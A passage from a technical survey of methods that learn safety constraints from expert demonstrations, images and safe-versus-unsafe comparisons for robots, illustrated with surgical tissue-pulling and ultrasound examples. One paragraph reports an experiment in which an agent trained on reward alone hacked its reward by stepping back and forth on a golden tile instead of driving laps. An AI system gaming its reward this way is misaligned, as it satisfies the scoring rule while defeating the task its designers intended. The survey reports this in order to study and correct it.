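This rule rejects constraints that explain little, but it can still accept ones based on little data. In the one-demonstration case, forbidding X removes half the probability, and forbidding the other unused path then removes half of what is left. A threshold low enough to accept the first step also accepts the second. Only a demonstration that uses the other path can show that it is allowed.

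Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found forbidden cells, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that nobody heading for the goal would make. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three cells elsewhere.

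For the tissue example, suppose again that a 3-newton pull takes 10 seconds and a 4-newton pull takes 8, and let β be 0.5 per second. If both were allowed, the maximum entropy model would predict that 73% of surgeons would pull at 4 newtons. The chance that ten recordings contain no such pull would then be about two in a million, so their absence is strong evidence of a limit. But if the harder pull saved no time, the model would still predict that half the surgeons would use it, and ten recordings without one would make a limit 1,024 times as likely as no limit. A method based on the KKT conditions would infer nothing in this case. The error arises because the maximum entropy model treats equally good options as equally popular, whereas surgeons with no reason to pull harder generally don't. Adding a small reward for gentleness to the task objective would reduce the error, but the designer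 would have to anticipate the need for it.

The method also needs demonstrations without any violations. One recorded pull at 3.5 newtons rules out a limit of 3 newtons, even if a thousand other recordings stay within it.

### Replacing the list of constraints with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs known, deterministic dynamics and a finite number of states, because it checks candidate constraints one by one. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of candidates with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output is close to 1 if action a is allowed in state s and close to 0 if it is forbidden. The safety cost of a step is 1 − ζ(s, a), and the score of a trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of ζ(s, a) over its steps.

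Z now covers far too many trajectories to add up, so the method estimates its effect by training a robot in a simulator. It alternates between two stages:

- **Policy.** The robot learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average safety cost, as the network currently defines it, below a very small budget.
- **Constraint.** The network raises its scores for the steps in the expert's runs and lowers them for the steps in the robot's runs.

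The second stage changes the network's parameters θ in the direction

average over expert runs of ∇_θ log ζ(τ) − average over robot runs of ∇_θ log ζ(τ).

Where the robot and the expert behave alike, the two terms cancel. In the tissue example, the network at first allows almost everything, and the robot soon learns that pulling at 4 newtons is faster. Since the surgeons never do this, the network marks 4 newtons as forbidden. The robot then tries the highest-reward behavior that the network still allows, and this repeats until the robot behaves like the surgeons.

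A flexible network could still forbid everything the surgeons did not do. Malik and colleagues counter this with a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective:

−δ Σ_τ |1 − ζ(τ)|.

The sum runs over the expert's and the robot's trajectories, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. This term penalises the network for marking any of these trajectories as forbidden, so the network does so only when it helps explain the surgeons' behaviour. This follows the convention of preferring the smallest constraint, so it again gives little protection against dangerous forces that bring no reward.

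Training a new policy in every round is slow, so the method reuses older runs for several updates of the network. It weights each step in those runs by the ratio of the step's new score to its old one, and stops updating when the network has changed too much for the old runs to be reliable. The weighting and the stopping rule both proved important in a test on the simulated robot HalfCheetah.

One experiment concerned reward hacking. An agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a track and earned 3 points whenever it entered a golden tile. Trained on the reward alone, it stepped back and forth on one tile and scored more than the expert. With the learned constraint, it drove laps. In two other experiments, the robots HalfCheetah and Ant earned reward for the distance they covered. Moving backwards was easier, but the expert never went further back than position −3. Both robots learned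 to respect this limit and matched the expert's reward.

GAIL-Constraint, an adapted imitation method, did equally well on these tasks. It trains a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the robot's and adds the result to the reward as a penalty. But when Malik and colleagues applied the constraint learned from Ant to other robots, only their own method led to expert-level performance. GAIL-Constraint had forbidden so much that the new robots broke no rules but achieved less than robots that ignored the constraint. However, the constraint in these tests was a single straight boundary at −3, which is about the easiest kind to learn.

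### Learning a limit on the average

Suppose the surgeons do exceed 3 newtons now and then, for an average of 2 seconds per operation. A method that learns only hard constraints has to conclude that such pulls are allowed. Gaurav and colleagues instead learn a limit on the average total safety cost. With G for average total reward and J_c for average total safety cost, as in the CMDP, they alternate between two problems:

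find the policy π that maximises G(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ ξ,

find the safety cost c that maximises the smallest J_c(π) among all policies found so far, subject to J_c(π_E) ≤ ξ.

Here π_E is the expert's policy. If the budget ξ is 1 and the safety cost is 0.5 for each second above 3 newtons, the surgeons' total cost is exactly 1, so what they did is allowed. A robot that stays above 3 newtons for 20 seconds to save time has a total cost of 10, which is over the budget and clearly separates it from the surgeons.

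Gaurav and colleagues prove that the robot ends up behaving like the expert if there are finitely many policies and no other policy gets exactly the same reward as the expert's. The proof needs a safety cost that separates the expert from every policy with a higher reward, and it uses the reward itself as that cost, rescaled so that the expert just meets the budget. In the tissue example, this amounts to a rule against finishing faster than the surgeons, regardless of how much force the robot uses. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned cost measures danger, even though the robot behaves correctly on the demonstrated task.

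The practical algorithm replaces the smallest cost among the earlier policies with a weighted average of their costs, which is easier to compute but loses the guarantee. It still recovered the constraints well in small simulations. The table gives the mean squared error of the learned constraint, averaged over five repetitions. In the CartPole tasks, a cart balances a pole:

| Task | GAIL-Constraint | Malik and colleagues | Gaurav and colleagues |
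|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CartPole, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| CartPole, stay in the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

If the true values are 0 and 1, a network that output 0.5 everywhere would have an error of 0.25, so several of these results are no better than a constant guess. Gaurav and colleagues suspect that Malik's method needs more careful tuning for each constraint.

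On grid B, GAIL-Constraint reproduced the expert's movements about as closely as Gaurav's method did (a dissimilarity of 1.29 compared with 1.26), but the constraint it learned had six times the error. A robot that behaves like the surgeons in the recorded task may therefore have learned the wrong limit, and nobody would notice until the task changed.

The method learns only one constraint and takes longer to train than the alternatives. Gaurav and colleagues also expect that if the experts are not optimal, it will learn false constraints that make their behaviour look optimal.

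### A contest over several tasks

Kim and colleagues describe constraint learning as a game between two players. One picks a policy π, and the other picks a safety cost c and a price λ for it. They compete over the value of

max over c and λ ≥ 0, min over π, of [G(π_E) − G(π)] + λ [J_c(π) − J_c(π_E)].

The first bracket is how much less reward the policy earns than the expert, and the second is how much more safety cost it incurs. The policy player tries to make both small. The constraint player cannot change the rewards, so it looks for a safety cost that is high for the policy's behavior and low for the expert's. A policy succeeds only if it earns as much reward as the expert and is no less safe than the expert under any plausible constraint.

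If the true constraint is among the candidates and the game runs long enough, at least one constraint tried along the way yields a policy that earns as much reward as the expert or more and is almost as safe. The expert doesn't have to be optimal. When Kim and colleagues repeated two of their tests with random noise added to the expert's actions, they no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the learned policy earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

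When the demonstrations cover only one task, the learned constraint tends to be too strict. Training usually rewards some randomness, so the policy visits every reachable state at least occasionally. The constraint player then gains by forbidding every state the expert did not visit, including safe ones. If all the recordings show surgeons holding tissue to the left, the constraint may forbid holding it to the right.

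The remedy is to sum the same expression over several tasks, each with its own reward and penalty weight but all sharing one safety cost. Once some recordings show tissue held to the right, forbidding this would count against those surgeons, so the constraint player has to allow it. The separate weights also avoid the impossibility result of Lindner and colleagues, which applies when every task has to use the same penalty.

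More varied tasks loosen the inferred constraint only where they lead the expert to behave in new ways. If no task requires more than 3 newtons, adding variety will not loosen the inferred force limit.

Kim and colleagues also prove when the recordings fully determine the constraint. The recordings must come from as many different experts as there are combinations of states and actions, so a problem with 100 states and 5 actions requires 500 experts. Each expert must be optimal and limited by the constraint, and none may be a blend of the others. A weaker result requires only that new tasks come from the same source as the recorded ones. With enough recorded tasks, the policies will be nearly as safe as the experts on average, though not necessarily on each task. The number of tasks the proof requires grows with the square of task length.

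In the experiments, a simulated ant first learned a speed limit of 0.75 and a boundary across the floor, each from a single task. The learned limits converged to the true ones over three repetitions. This was a favourable test, because Kim and colleagues let the first constraint depend only on speed and the second only on position.

The harder test was a maze with ten tasks, each with its own start and goal. The ant trained in a simulator where it could walk through the walls, and had to work out where they were from the experts' routes. With data from all ten tasks, it matched the experts' reward and safety after one round, and further rounds recovered most of the maze. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed, because each had its own imaginary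 walls.

### When there are few recordings

A network trained on the expert's and the robot's runs can produce arbitrary outputs for states that neither visited. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call this epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more data would reduce, unlike uncertainty from randomness in the environment.

One response is to learn a range of plausible constraints instead of a single one. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) did this in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with VICRL, a method that learns a probability distribution over candidate constraints but in practice uses the average of that distribution. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the average constraint may well be looser than the true one.

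They let the user choose a confidence level and use a cautious estimate instead of the average. For each trajectory, their network estimates how much evidence there is that people would judge it safe. Suppose a new way of pulling resembles four safe recordings and no unsafe ones. If we start with no opinion, the average estimate is that 83% of people would call it safe, but we can only be 90% confident that at least 63% would. With 49 similar recordings, the two figures are 98% and 95%. Fewer recordings therefore lead to a stricter constraint, and each new one can loosen it.

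In simulations with the confidence set to 80%, the share of runs with violations eventually fell below 20% whether there were 100, 200 or 300 expert trajectories, and the reward rose with the number of trajectories. With 150 trajectories, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% lowered both violations and reward. So if a robot is too cautious to be useful at the confidence level a hospital requires, the hospital needs more recordings.

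The confidence level is not a guarantee, because the network that estimates the evidence learned from the same few recordings. At a confidence of 70%, violations stayed above 30% on one of the five simulated robots. Even 90% confidence would be far too low for a limit meant to prevent torn organs.

Xu and Liu (2024) address both kinds of uncertainty in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. To handle randomness, they limit the average over the worst outcomes instead of the average over all outcomes. In the earlier example of 99 operations at 2 newtons and one at 50, the overall average is within the limit of 3, but the worst five operations average 11.6. To handle scarce data, they train a second network to generate extra trajectories that resemble the expert's or the robot's, and label each one accordingly. In simulations with random dynamics,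 their method earned more reward with fewer violations than its competitors. It still can't determine what happens at 4 newtons from recorded pulls of 2 and 3, because the generated trajectories can smooth the constraint between those pulls but add no new facts about tissue.

### Avoiding unfamiliar states without learning a constraint

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that judging whole trajectories makes robots too cautious. If a network gives each of 1,000 steps a safety score of 0.99, the scores multiply to about 0.00004, so the trajectory looks forbidden even though each step is almost certainly safe. Their method, SafeQIL, judges individual states and never produces an explicit constraint.

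It works with Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. A second network estimates the probability φ(s) that a state s comes from the demonstrations. Where φ(s) is high, the robot learns from the ordinary reward. Where it is low, two things change:

- The robot receives a penalty of log φ(s), which is −0.7 when φ(s) is 0.5 and −4.6 when it is 0.01.
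- Training pushes the Q-value down if it exceeds the value of the most similar demonstrated state.

A 4-newton pull would then look no better than the closest recorded pull, however much time it saved. If the robot ends up at 4 newtons anyway, actions that return it to familiar states have the highest values, so it also learns to recover.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, with a person steering a small robot by keyboard and never breaking a rule. The table gives average reward and average safety cost over three repetitions. SAC is a standard learning algorithm that ignores safety, and SAC-GAIL is an imitation method:

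| Task (reward / safety cost) | Person | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 |
| Press the right button | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 |
| Push a box | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 |

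On all four tasks, SafeQIL lowered the safety cost by 30% to 93% compared with SAC and had a lower average cost than Malik's method. VICRL was safer on three tasks but performed very badly on two of them. No method came close to the person, who broke no rules and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. SafeQIL's reward was negative on the last two tasks, where a robot that stood still would score about zero.

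The evidence for the cap on Q-values is weak. Removing the cap lowered the average safety cost on the first task from 34.2 to 29.0, though the cost varied much more between repetitions. Removing the penalty for unfamiliar states had a clearer effect, raising the average cost to 45.0.

More demonstrations generally made the results worse for SafeQIL and most of its competitors. With eight times as many demonstrations, SafeQIL's cost on the first task varied so much that its pessimistic estimate (the average plus one standard deviation) was slightly higher than SAC's. The demonstrations came from one person at a keyboard, and Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that this person's strategy drifted over days of recording, so that similar states came with conflicting actions. Pooling recordings from many surgeons could cause the same problem.

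### What the robot has to break while it learns

All of these methods require a known reward. In the obstacle experiment, Scobee and Sastry learned it from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The surgical equivalent would be to observe how hard surgeons pull on model tissue that cannot tear, such as silicone. But they might, out of habit, pull as gently as they do on real tissue. The learned reward would then already explain the gentle pulling, and the method would miss the force limit.

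The neural methods also require an environment where the robot can practise. They infer constraints by comparing what the robot does for reward with what the expert does, so the robot usually has to break a constraint before the network can learn it. Subramanian and colleagues note that competing methods break constraints many times before they learn reasonable ones. SafeQIL also learns by trial and error, and it was still breaking constraints when training ended.

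On living tissue, each of those violations could cause an injury, so training has to take place in a simulator or on a model. The simulator does not have to include the force at which tissue tears, just as the maze simulator did not contain the walls. But it must correctly predict how far tissue stretches at 4 or 5 newtons and how much sooner the view opens. If it underestimates the benefit of pulling harder, the robot has no reason to try it, and the constraint may still allow dangerous forces. If it overestimates the benefit, the robot may infer a limit because the surgeons didn't pull harder, even though doing so would have helped less than the simulator predicts. The surgeons' recordings cannot correct either mistake, because they contain no pulls above 3 newtons.

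Malik and colleagues named a further goal of learning constraints from fixed recordings alone, for settings where even a simulator is hard to build. CF-KKT and ICSDICE learn this way, but the surgeons' recordings contain no data above 3 newtons, so a dynamics model learned from them has the same gap.

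## Learning constraints from images and surgeons' comparisons

Most of the methods so far start from a few known quantities, such as force, speed or position, but hospitals mostly have images. Beuret describes a growing collection of recorded operations, mostly safe, mostly unlabelled and rarely optimal, with much of the information held in ordinary video, X-ray or ultrasound. A program has to work out from these images what is happening to the tissue before it can learn a limit from them.

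### Turning images into a state with a memory

A 128-by-128-pixel colour image contains 49,152 numbers. A small camera movement changes almost all of them without making the operation more dangerous, while a vessel coming into view may change only a few hundred. A program that learned a safety cost directly from pixels would need enough labelled examples to learn to recognise what is in the image as well as what is dangerous.

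A single image also doesn't show what happened earlier. It may show a grasper holding tissue, but not whether the grasper has been there for ten seconds or twenty minutes. If blood has just covered a vessel, the image doesn't show the vessel, even though it is still in the same place.

A world model can help with both problems. It compresses the images into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how actions will change it. Beuret uses a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which updates the latent state z_t at each time step in two stages:

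- **Prediction.** From the previous latent state z_{t−1} and action a_{t−1}, the model computes a provisional state ẑ_t.
- **Correction.** It combines ẑ_t with the new image o_t to produce z_t.

Since each state builds on the one before, z_t can still contain information about a vessel that was visible a minute ago. In training, the model learns to reconstruct each image from the latent state and to make its predictions agree with its corrected states. Neither task requires safety labels, so a hospital can train the model on all of its recordings. People need to label or compare only a few of them, because the safety cost is a function of a short latent state instead of a whole image.

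The model can also serve as a simulator. If it skips the correction stage and keeps predicting, it produces an imagined trajectory for any sequence of actions.

Clinical videos often come without a record of the actions taken. *SonoWorld* (2026) therefore learns mostly from unlabelled clinical ultrasound videos, then uses a small set of scans with a tracked probe to learn how the image changes when the probe moves. The world model in *Action-Conditioned World Model for Goal Plane Guidance in Robotic Neck Ultrasound* (2026) learns from images paired with probe movements, without labels showing which movement was best.

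Memory can also fail over long scans. Zhang, Mailhe and colleagues (2026) argue in *SonoAtlasWorld* that past images and probe movements alone do not keep the anatomy consistent, so they build their model around an explicit three-dimensional anatomy. As they generated more training scans with it, a robot's success at finding the required view on unfamiliar simulated anatomies rose from 48.2% to 81.2%. Learning a limit on how hard the probe presses would also require force readings, because the probe's position does not determine the force on soft tissue.

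### What the latent state may leave out

A thin vessel covering 50 pixels takes up 0.3% of a 128-by-128 image. A model trained to reconstruct images can ignore the vessel with little increase in reconstruction error, even though a surgeon who ignored it could injure the patient.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tests how well latent states separate safe actions from hazards. It divides the latent space into cells and measures the share of safe transitions that fall in the same cell as a hazard. This share was 96 to 97% for a world model trained without safety labels, and 44 to 46% for a separate 20-dimensional latent state trained only on safety labels. When filters built on the two states missed hazards at the same rate, the one using the safety-trained state refused about half as many safe actions. Adding the safety labels to the world model's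 own training helped very little.

Beuret reports that the RSSM's latent states contained enough information for the constraints of interest, but suspects that features learned without any safety signal are a poor choice in general.

More labels cannot help if the danger is not visible in the observations. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) identifies a central assumption of safe control in latent space, that the variables defining the constraint must be observable in the latent state. The two silicone flaps that Abdelaal and colleagues made looked the same, but one was almost three times as stiff. A model that receives only images and joint angles could give both flaps the same latent state, and therefore the same safety cost, at the same stretch, even though the forces differ greatly. A force sensor would solve this, and Beuret suggests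 a hybrid in which the model also learns to predict forces and positions from its latent state.

### Beuret's three steps

Beuret's pipeline, published as a blog post in December 2025, puts a world model and a learned constraint together:

1. **Learn features offline.** Train the RSSM on recorded operations, without safety labels.
2. **Learn the constraint offline.** Use a small number of human judgements to learn which latent states or trajectories are unsafe. Beuret offers two ways of doing this, one geometric and one based on comparisons.
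3. **Plan in imagination.** Let the world model generate trajectories, and train a policy to earn as much predicted reward as it can while keeping the learned safety cost within its budget.

For the tissue example, a hospital would first train the world model on all its recordings of surgeons holding tissue back. Surgeons would then judge a few dozen of those recordings. Finally, the program would use the world model to try many ways of pulling the tissue, and no patient would be involved until somebody tested the finished policy.

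Because the steps are separate, the hospital can revise the constraint without retraining the world model, and the constraint learners do not need to know the reward or assume that the surgeons were optimal. Beuret assumes instead that the recordings cover the boundary of safe behaviour well enough. In the tissue example, that assumption fails if the true limit is 6 newtons and nobody pulled harder than 3. The third step still needs a reward, which somebody must define or the world model must learn to predict.

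Like any dynamics model learned from safe recordings, the world model was trained without examples of tissue tearing. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) avoids this gap by assuming that the data contain violations as well as safe behaviour, and that every observation includes the distance to the nearest violation. However, its planner enforces safety only in the learned model, not in the real environment.

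Beuret demonstrates the approach on ultrasound probe navigation. In an illustration, the violations predicted by the learned cost match the true ones well, but the post gives no numerical results. Beuret promises technical papers, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026. Beuret leaves tests with real clinical demonstrations and expert comparisons for future work. For now, the pipeline is a reasoned design, and evidence for its parts has to come from other people's experiments.

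### Fencing off safe behaviour with flat boundaries

Beuret's geometric method starts from the convex hull of safe demonstrations, which guarantees safety when costs are linear in known features. In high dimensions, however, the hull can have too many flat sides for a planner to use each one as a constraint. A hull of 100 points in 20 dimensions can have more than six trillion sides.

The exact hull would also be too strict. Suppose a hospital has 50 safe demonstrations, each described by 200 independent numbers. A new run is outside the hull if even one of its numbers is outside the range recorded in those demonstrations. For a safe run, the chance of this is 2 in 51 for any one number, so the chance that all 200 are within range is only about 1 in 3,000.

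Beuret therefore uses a convex polytope machine, which replaces the hull with a region that has a chosen number K of flat sides:

w_k · x ≤ b_k for every k = 1, …, K.

Here x is the point to be judged, and the method learns the direction w_k and position b_k of each side. A safe example must satisfy all K conditions, and an unsafe example must break at least one. The method also tries to leave a margin between the sides and the examples, and adjusting this margin makes the region more or less conservative.

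The approximation can accept policies that the exact hull could not certify as safe. In the hull example, the three surgeons' policies were (2, 6), (6, 2) and (2, 2), in seconds at high tension and seconds near a vessel. If we add one unsafe example at (8, 8) and allow the approximation a single side, the widest margin puts the boundary halfway between the unsafe example and the nearest edge of the triangle, at a combined total of 12 seconds. The policy at (5, 5) is then inside, although the exact hull could not certify it because the true limit might be a combined 8 seconds. A policy with no time at high tension and 11 seconds near the vessel is also inside, although no surgeon spent more than 6 seconds there.

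If the unsafe example were at (5, 5) instead, the boundary would move in to a total of 9 seconds. Unsafe examples just beyond the limit are therefore the most useful, and a hospital with only safe recordings has none. Beuret suggests generating artificial unsafe examples in simulation. Zhang and colleagues similarly use imagined trajectories, but they need a known reward to tell which are probably unsafe.

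More sides allow a closer fit, but each adds a constraint that the planner must balance against the others. Beuret says it is unclear how to balance many constraints without making training unstable. It is also unclear whether the sides correspond to separate safety rules. Since the method loses the hull's guarantee anyway, Beuret usually prefers comparisons, which seem to generalise better and need less tuning.

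### Asking which recording is safer

Few surgeons could say whether a pull deserves a safety cost of 2 or 3, but many could watch two recordings and pick the safer one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. If trajectories A and B have total safety costs C(A) and C(B), the probability that a surgeon picks A as the safer one is

P(A is safer) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(A) − C(B))).

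With costs of 2 and 3, the exponent is −1 and the probability is 73%. The probability is 50% when the costs are equal and 95% when they are 2 and 5.

A program uses this formula to infer costs from the surgeons' choices. A neural network assigns a cost to every latent state, and the program adds up these costs over each recording. It then adjusts the network to make the surgeons' choices as probable as possible. Because each choice concerns a whole recording, a single choice does not identify the dangerous moment. But if surgeons keep preferring recordings without a sudden jerk, the network can fit their choices by giving jerks a high cost.

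Learning from comparisons works even if every recording is safe, because a surgeon can still prefer a 2-newton pull to a 3-newton one. The surgeon also chooses based on knowledge of tissue from other operations, which adds information that the recordings lack.

The resulting unit is odd because it measures how consistently surgeons tell two recordings apart. If 73% of them prefer a 2-newton pull to a 3-newton pull, the 2-newton pull's cost is lower by 1. A network that extended this trend linearly would add another 1 at 4 newtons. If the tissue tears at 3.5 newtons, the real danger jumps there, but comparisons between safe pulls would not reveal it.

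### Comparisons do not set the budget

The formula depends only on the difference between the two costs, so costs of 12 and 13 give the same 73% as costs of 2 and 3. But a budget of 5 would allow both recordings in the second pair and neither in the first. Comparisons can therefore rank every recording correctly without showing which of them, if any, are too dangerous.

The budget has to come from another source. A hospital that trusts all its recordings could set it to the highest cost among them, but this would again be only a lower bound on the limit.

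Safe and unsafe labels can do better. Li and colleagues treat each label as one more comparison, between the recording and an imaginary trajectory that lies exactly at the limit. If that trajectory has a cost of 0, the formula becomes

P(A is safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(A))),

so safe recordings should end up with costs below 0 and unsafe ones with costs above it. This fixes the zero point that comparisons leave open, but only if people have unsafe recordings to label.

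A learned cost can rank every run correctly and have the correct zero point, yet still make a policy look safer than it is. A constrained Markov decision process limits the average cost, and real safety costs often include a few very large values because one accident can lead to others. For example, if nine runs have a true cost of 1 and a tenth has a true cost of 31, the average is 4, which exceeds a limit of 3. A learned cost that assigns 6 to the tenth run and 1 to each of the others preserves the ranking but lowers the average to 1.5, so the policy appears to meet the limit. Li and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry models tend to underestimate the average cost in this way because the costs they produce are distributed fairly symmetrically.

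Their remedy is a "dead zone", which requires unsafe runs to have a cost above some positive number δ instead of above 0. When an unsafe run has an estimated cost of 0, ordinary training pushes it upwards with a strength of 0.5. With δ = 2, the strength is 0.88. Li and colleagues prove that this makes high learned costs more common, and report that it improved both safety and reward in simulated benchmarks. They do not prove that the high costs become accurate. If the tenth run's cost rose from 6 to 15, the average would be 2.4 and the policy would still pass.

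### Taking the highest of several estimates

A neural network trained on a few dozen comparisons can predict almost any cost for situations that the comparisons do not cover. Beuret therefore trains several networks on the same comparisons and uses the highest predicted cost as a cautious estimate. If three networks predict costs of 1, 1.2 and 4 for a new pull, the cautious estimate is 4, whereas the average is about 2.1. For a familiar pull, they might predict 1, 1.1 and 1.2, so the cautious estimate of 1.2 is close to the average of 1.1.

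The networks need a common zero point before their costs can be compared. The surgeons' comparisons determine only the differences in cost between trajectories, so one network could add 10 to every cost and still fit their choices equally well. Its estimate would then always be the highest, and disagreement between the networks would no longer matter. One solution is to shift each network's costs so that the same reference recording scores 0. The budget must also be set for the highest estimate, because a budget chosen for the average would be too strict.

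Disagreement among the networks is a useful warning, but the networks can agree and still be wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence of safety. If they learn from gentle pulls that cost rises slowly with force, they may all extend the same slow rise to 5 newtons. Beuret acknowledges that comparisons between safe trajectories can make the learned costs too low in places nobody visited. A larger and more varied set of recordings would help, as long as some of them come near the limit.

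### Labelling failures in latent space

Latent safety filters, introduced in 2025, learn from labelled failures. They are meant to prevent accidents that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define by a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) explains that people mark which recorded images show a failure, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to give the latent states of those images a negative value and all others a positive one.

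Avoiding failure states is not enough, because a robot can be in a harmless state from which a failure is no longer avoidable. The filter therefore also learns a value V(z), the lowest classifier value that will occur from z onwards if the robot does its best to stay safe. Without discounting, it satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state that follows action a. The minimum keeps track of the worst moment, so one failure cannot be cancelled out by many safe steps. A negative V(z) means that the robot is bound to fail. The filter computes all this in the world model's imagination and replaces a proposed action with a safer one if it would lead to such a state. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replace this abrupt switch with a smoother correction and report twice the success rate.

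An ordinary latent safety filter has a fixed definition of failure. AnySafe lets the user, while the robot is in use, supply an image of what to avoid. It compares the robot's current latent state with that of the image and counts the current state as a failure if the two are similar enough. Because comparing raw latent states measures similarity poorly, a second network first learns from labelled pairs of images to keep only the features that matter.

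The threshold for "similar enough" is set by a statistical method called conformal prediction. A user labels pairs of images that show the same failure, and the method chooses the threshold so that at least a specified share of new such pairs will fall within it. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses the same general method to calibrate a safety classifier in latent space and builds the classifier into a planner.

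Agrawal and colleagues first tested AnySafe on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The world model learned from 4,000 recorded drives, and the user's image showed a place that the car had to stay half a metre away from. The table compares it with two filters for a single fixed place and with a version that uses raw latent states. The published error rates imply that a "false positive" is a doomed state that the filter passes as safe, because the paper's positive class makes up more than three quarters of all states:

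| Filter | Doomed states passed as safe | Safe starts that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed place, exact position known | 3.0% | 96.0% |
| Fixed place, images only | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe, any place, images only | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe with raw latent states | 48.0% | 83.6% |

AnySafe kept the car safe about as well as the fixed image-based filter but missed twice as many doomed states. The version with raw latent states missed almost half, which supports the suspicion that features learned without safety labels are not enough. F1, a common summary score, falls only from 0.971 to 0.933, so it understates the increase in missed doomed states.

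The user had set the calibration to catch at least 99.5% of failures. AnySafe still passed 8.2% of doomed states because the statistical guarantee covers only the similarity between images, not the learned value V, which predicts whether the car will end up in a failure. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they assume errors in V are small.

They also tested AnySafe on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table. They trained the world model on 300 runs steered by a person and 1,000 runs of random movements, and labelled 300 trajectories and 4,000 images. In 30 replayed runs that headed for a forbidden area, fewer than 2% of states came closer to it than the threshold allowed. When the forbidden area lay between two of the areas for which the team had trained fixed filters, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the fixed filters did.

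A surgical version could be convenient because a surgeon could show the robot a picture of overstretched tissue instead of writing a rule. However, AnySafe can adapt only to images like those in the world model's training data. If the recordings contain no overstretched tissue, the model will not encode the picture as a reliable latent state. Researchers cannot collect the missing data by performing 1,000 runs of random movements in a patient.

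### Learning from recordings that show what to avoid

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses labels on whole recordings. It starts with a large mixed set in which the task is always done well but with varying safety. A second, smaller set, called "non-preferred", contains recordings that people have picked out as examples of what to avoid. Nobody has to mark the dangerous moment, supply a reward or compare recordings in pairs.

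The method learns a safety cost by assuming that a non-preferred recording is worse than a recording from the mixed set. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to five-step pieces of the recordings. Some of these comparisons are wrong because the mixed set also contains dangerous recordings, but most are correct. A further training term gives steps from the same piece similar internal representations.

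The robot then learns to copy the actions in the mixed set while avoiding those with a high predicted safety cost. Copying replaces the reward, since every recording in the set shows the task done well.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three in which a small robot had to avoid hazards. For each task, they randomly chose 50 non-preferred recordings from those with high reward and safety costs in the top 30%. They report that, averaged over the tasks, OSIL outperformed the best competing method by nearly 2.8 times, with similar task performance.

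That ratio depends on the scale. A score of 0 is the safety cost of a reference method that had access to the true rewards and costs, and a score of 1 is the highest possible cost. If the reference has a cost of 20 and the maximum is 200, policies with costs of 25 and 34 score 0.028 and 0.078. The second score is 2.8 times the first, although the second policy's cost is only 36% higher. It is more informative that OSIL came close to the reference method without access to any rewards or costs.

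The learned cost matched the true cost well on three of the tasks and only partly on the other three. The partial matches included a swimming robot with a speed limit, the task where the two sets of recordings differed least. Its non-preferred recordings had an average cost of 155, compared with 110 for the mixed set. For a walking robot, where the learned cost matched well, the averages were 616 and 125.

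On one task, Burnwal and colleagues also found that performance fell gradually as they cut the non-preferred set from 50 recordings to 5, but OSIL still outperformed the competing methods. It also did so when 20% of the non-preferred recordings were included by mistake. When these recordings showed poor task performance as well as danger, no method, including OSIL, learned to be safe. A hospital would therefore need recordings of operations that went well in every respect except safety, and recordings of complications may not qualify.

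OSIL also leaves the budget problem unsolved. It starts with a budget but in practice replaces it with a penalty weight, set to 0.01 for the speed tasks and 0.005 for the others. The results are sensitive to this weight. Researchers can check it against the true safety cost in a simulator, but not in a hospital, where that cost is unknown and has to be learned.

### Which methods can start from safe recordings

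One method in this group needs no human judgement beyond the choice of demonstrations. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, treat latent states that resemble expert demonstrations as safe and all others as unsafe. This is support estimation with images. However, the model that predicts the effects of actions also learns from runs by an imperfect policy, which could be dangerous to collect in surgery. The other methods need more from people:

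| Method | Recordings | What people add | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Song | Expert demonstrations and runs by an imperfect policy | Nothing | Similarity to the demonstrations |
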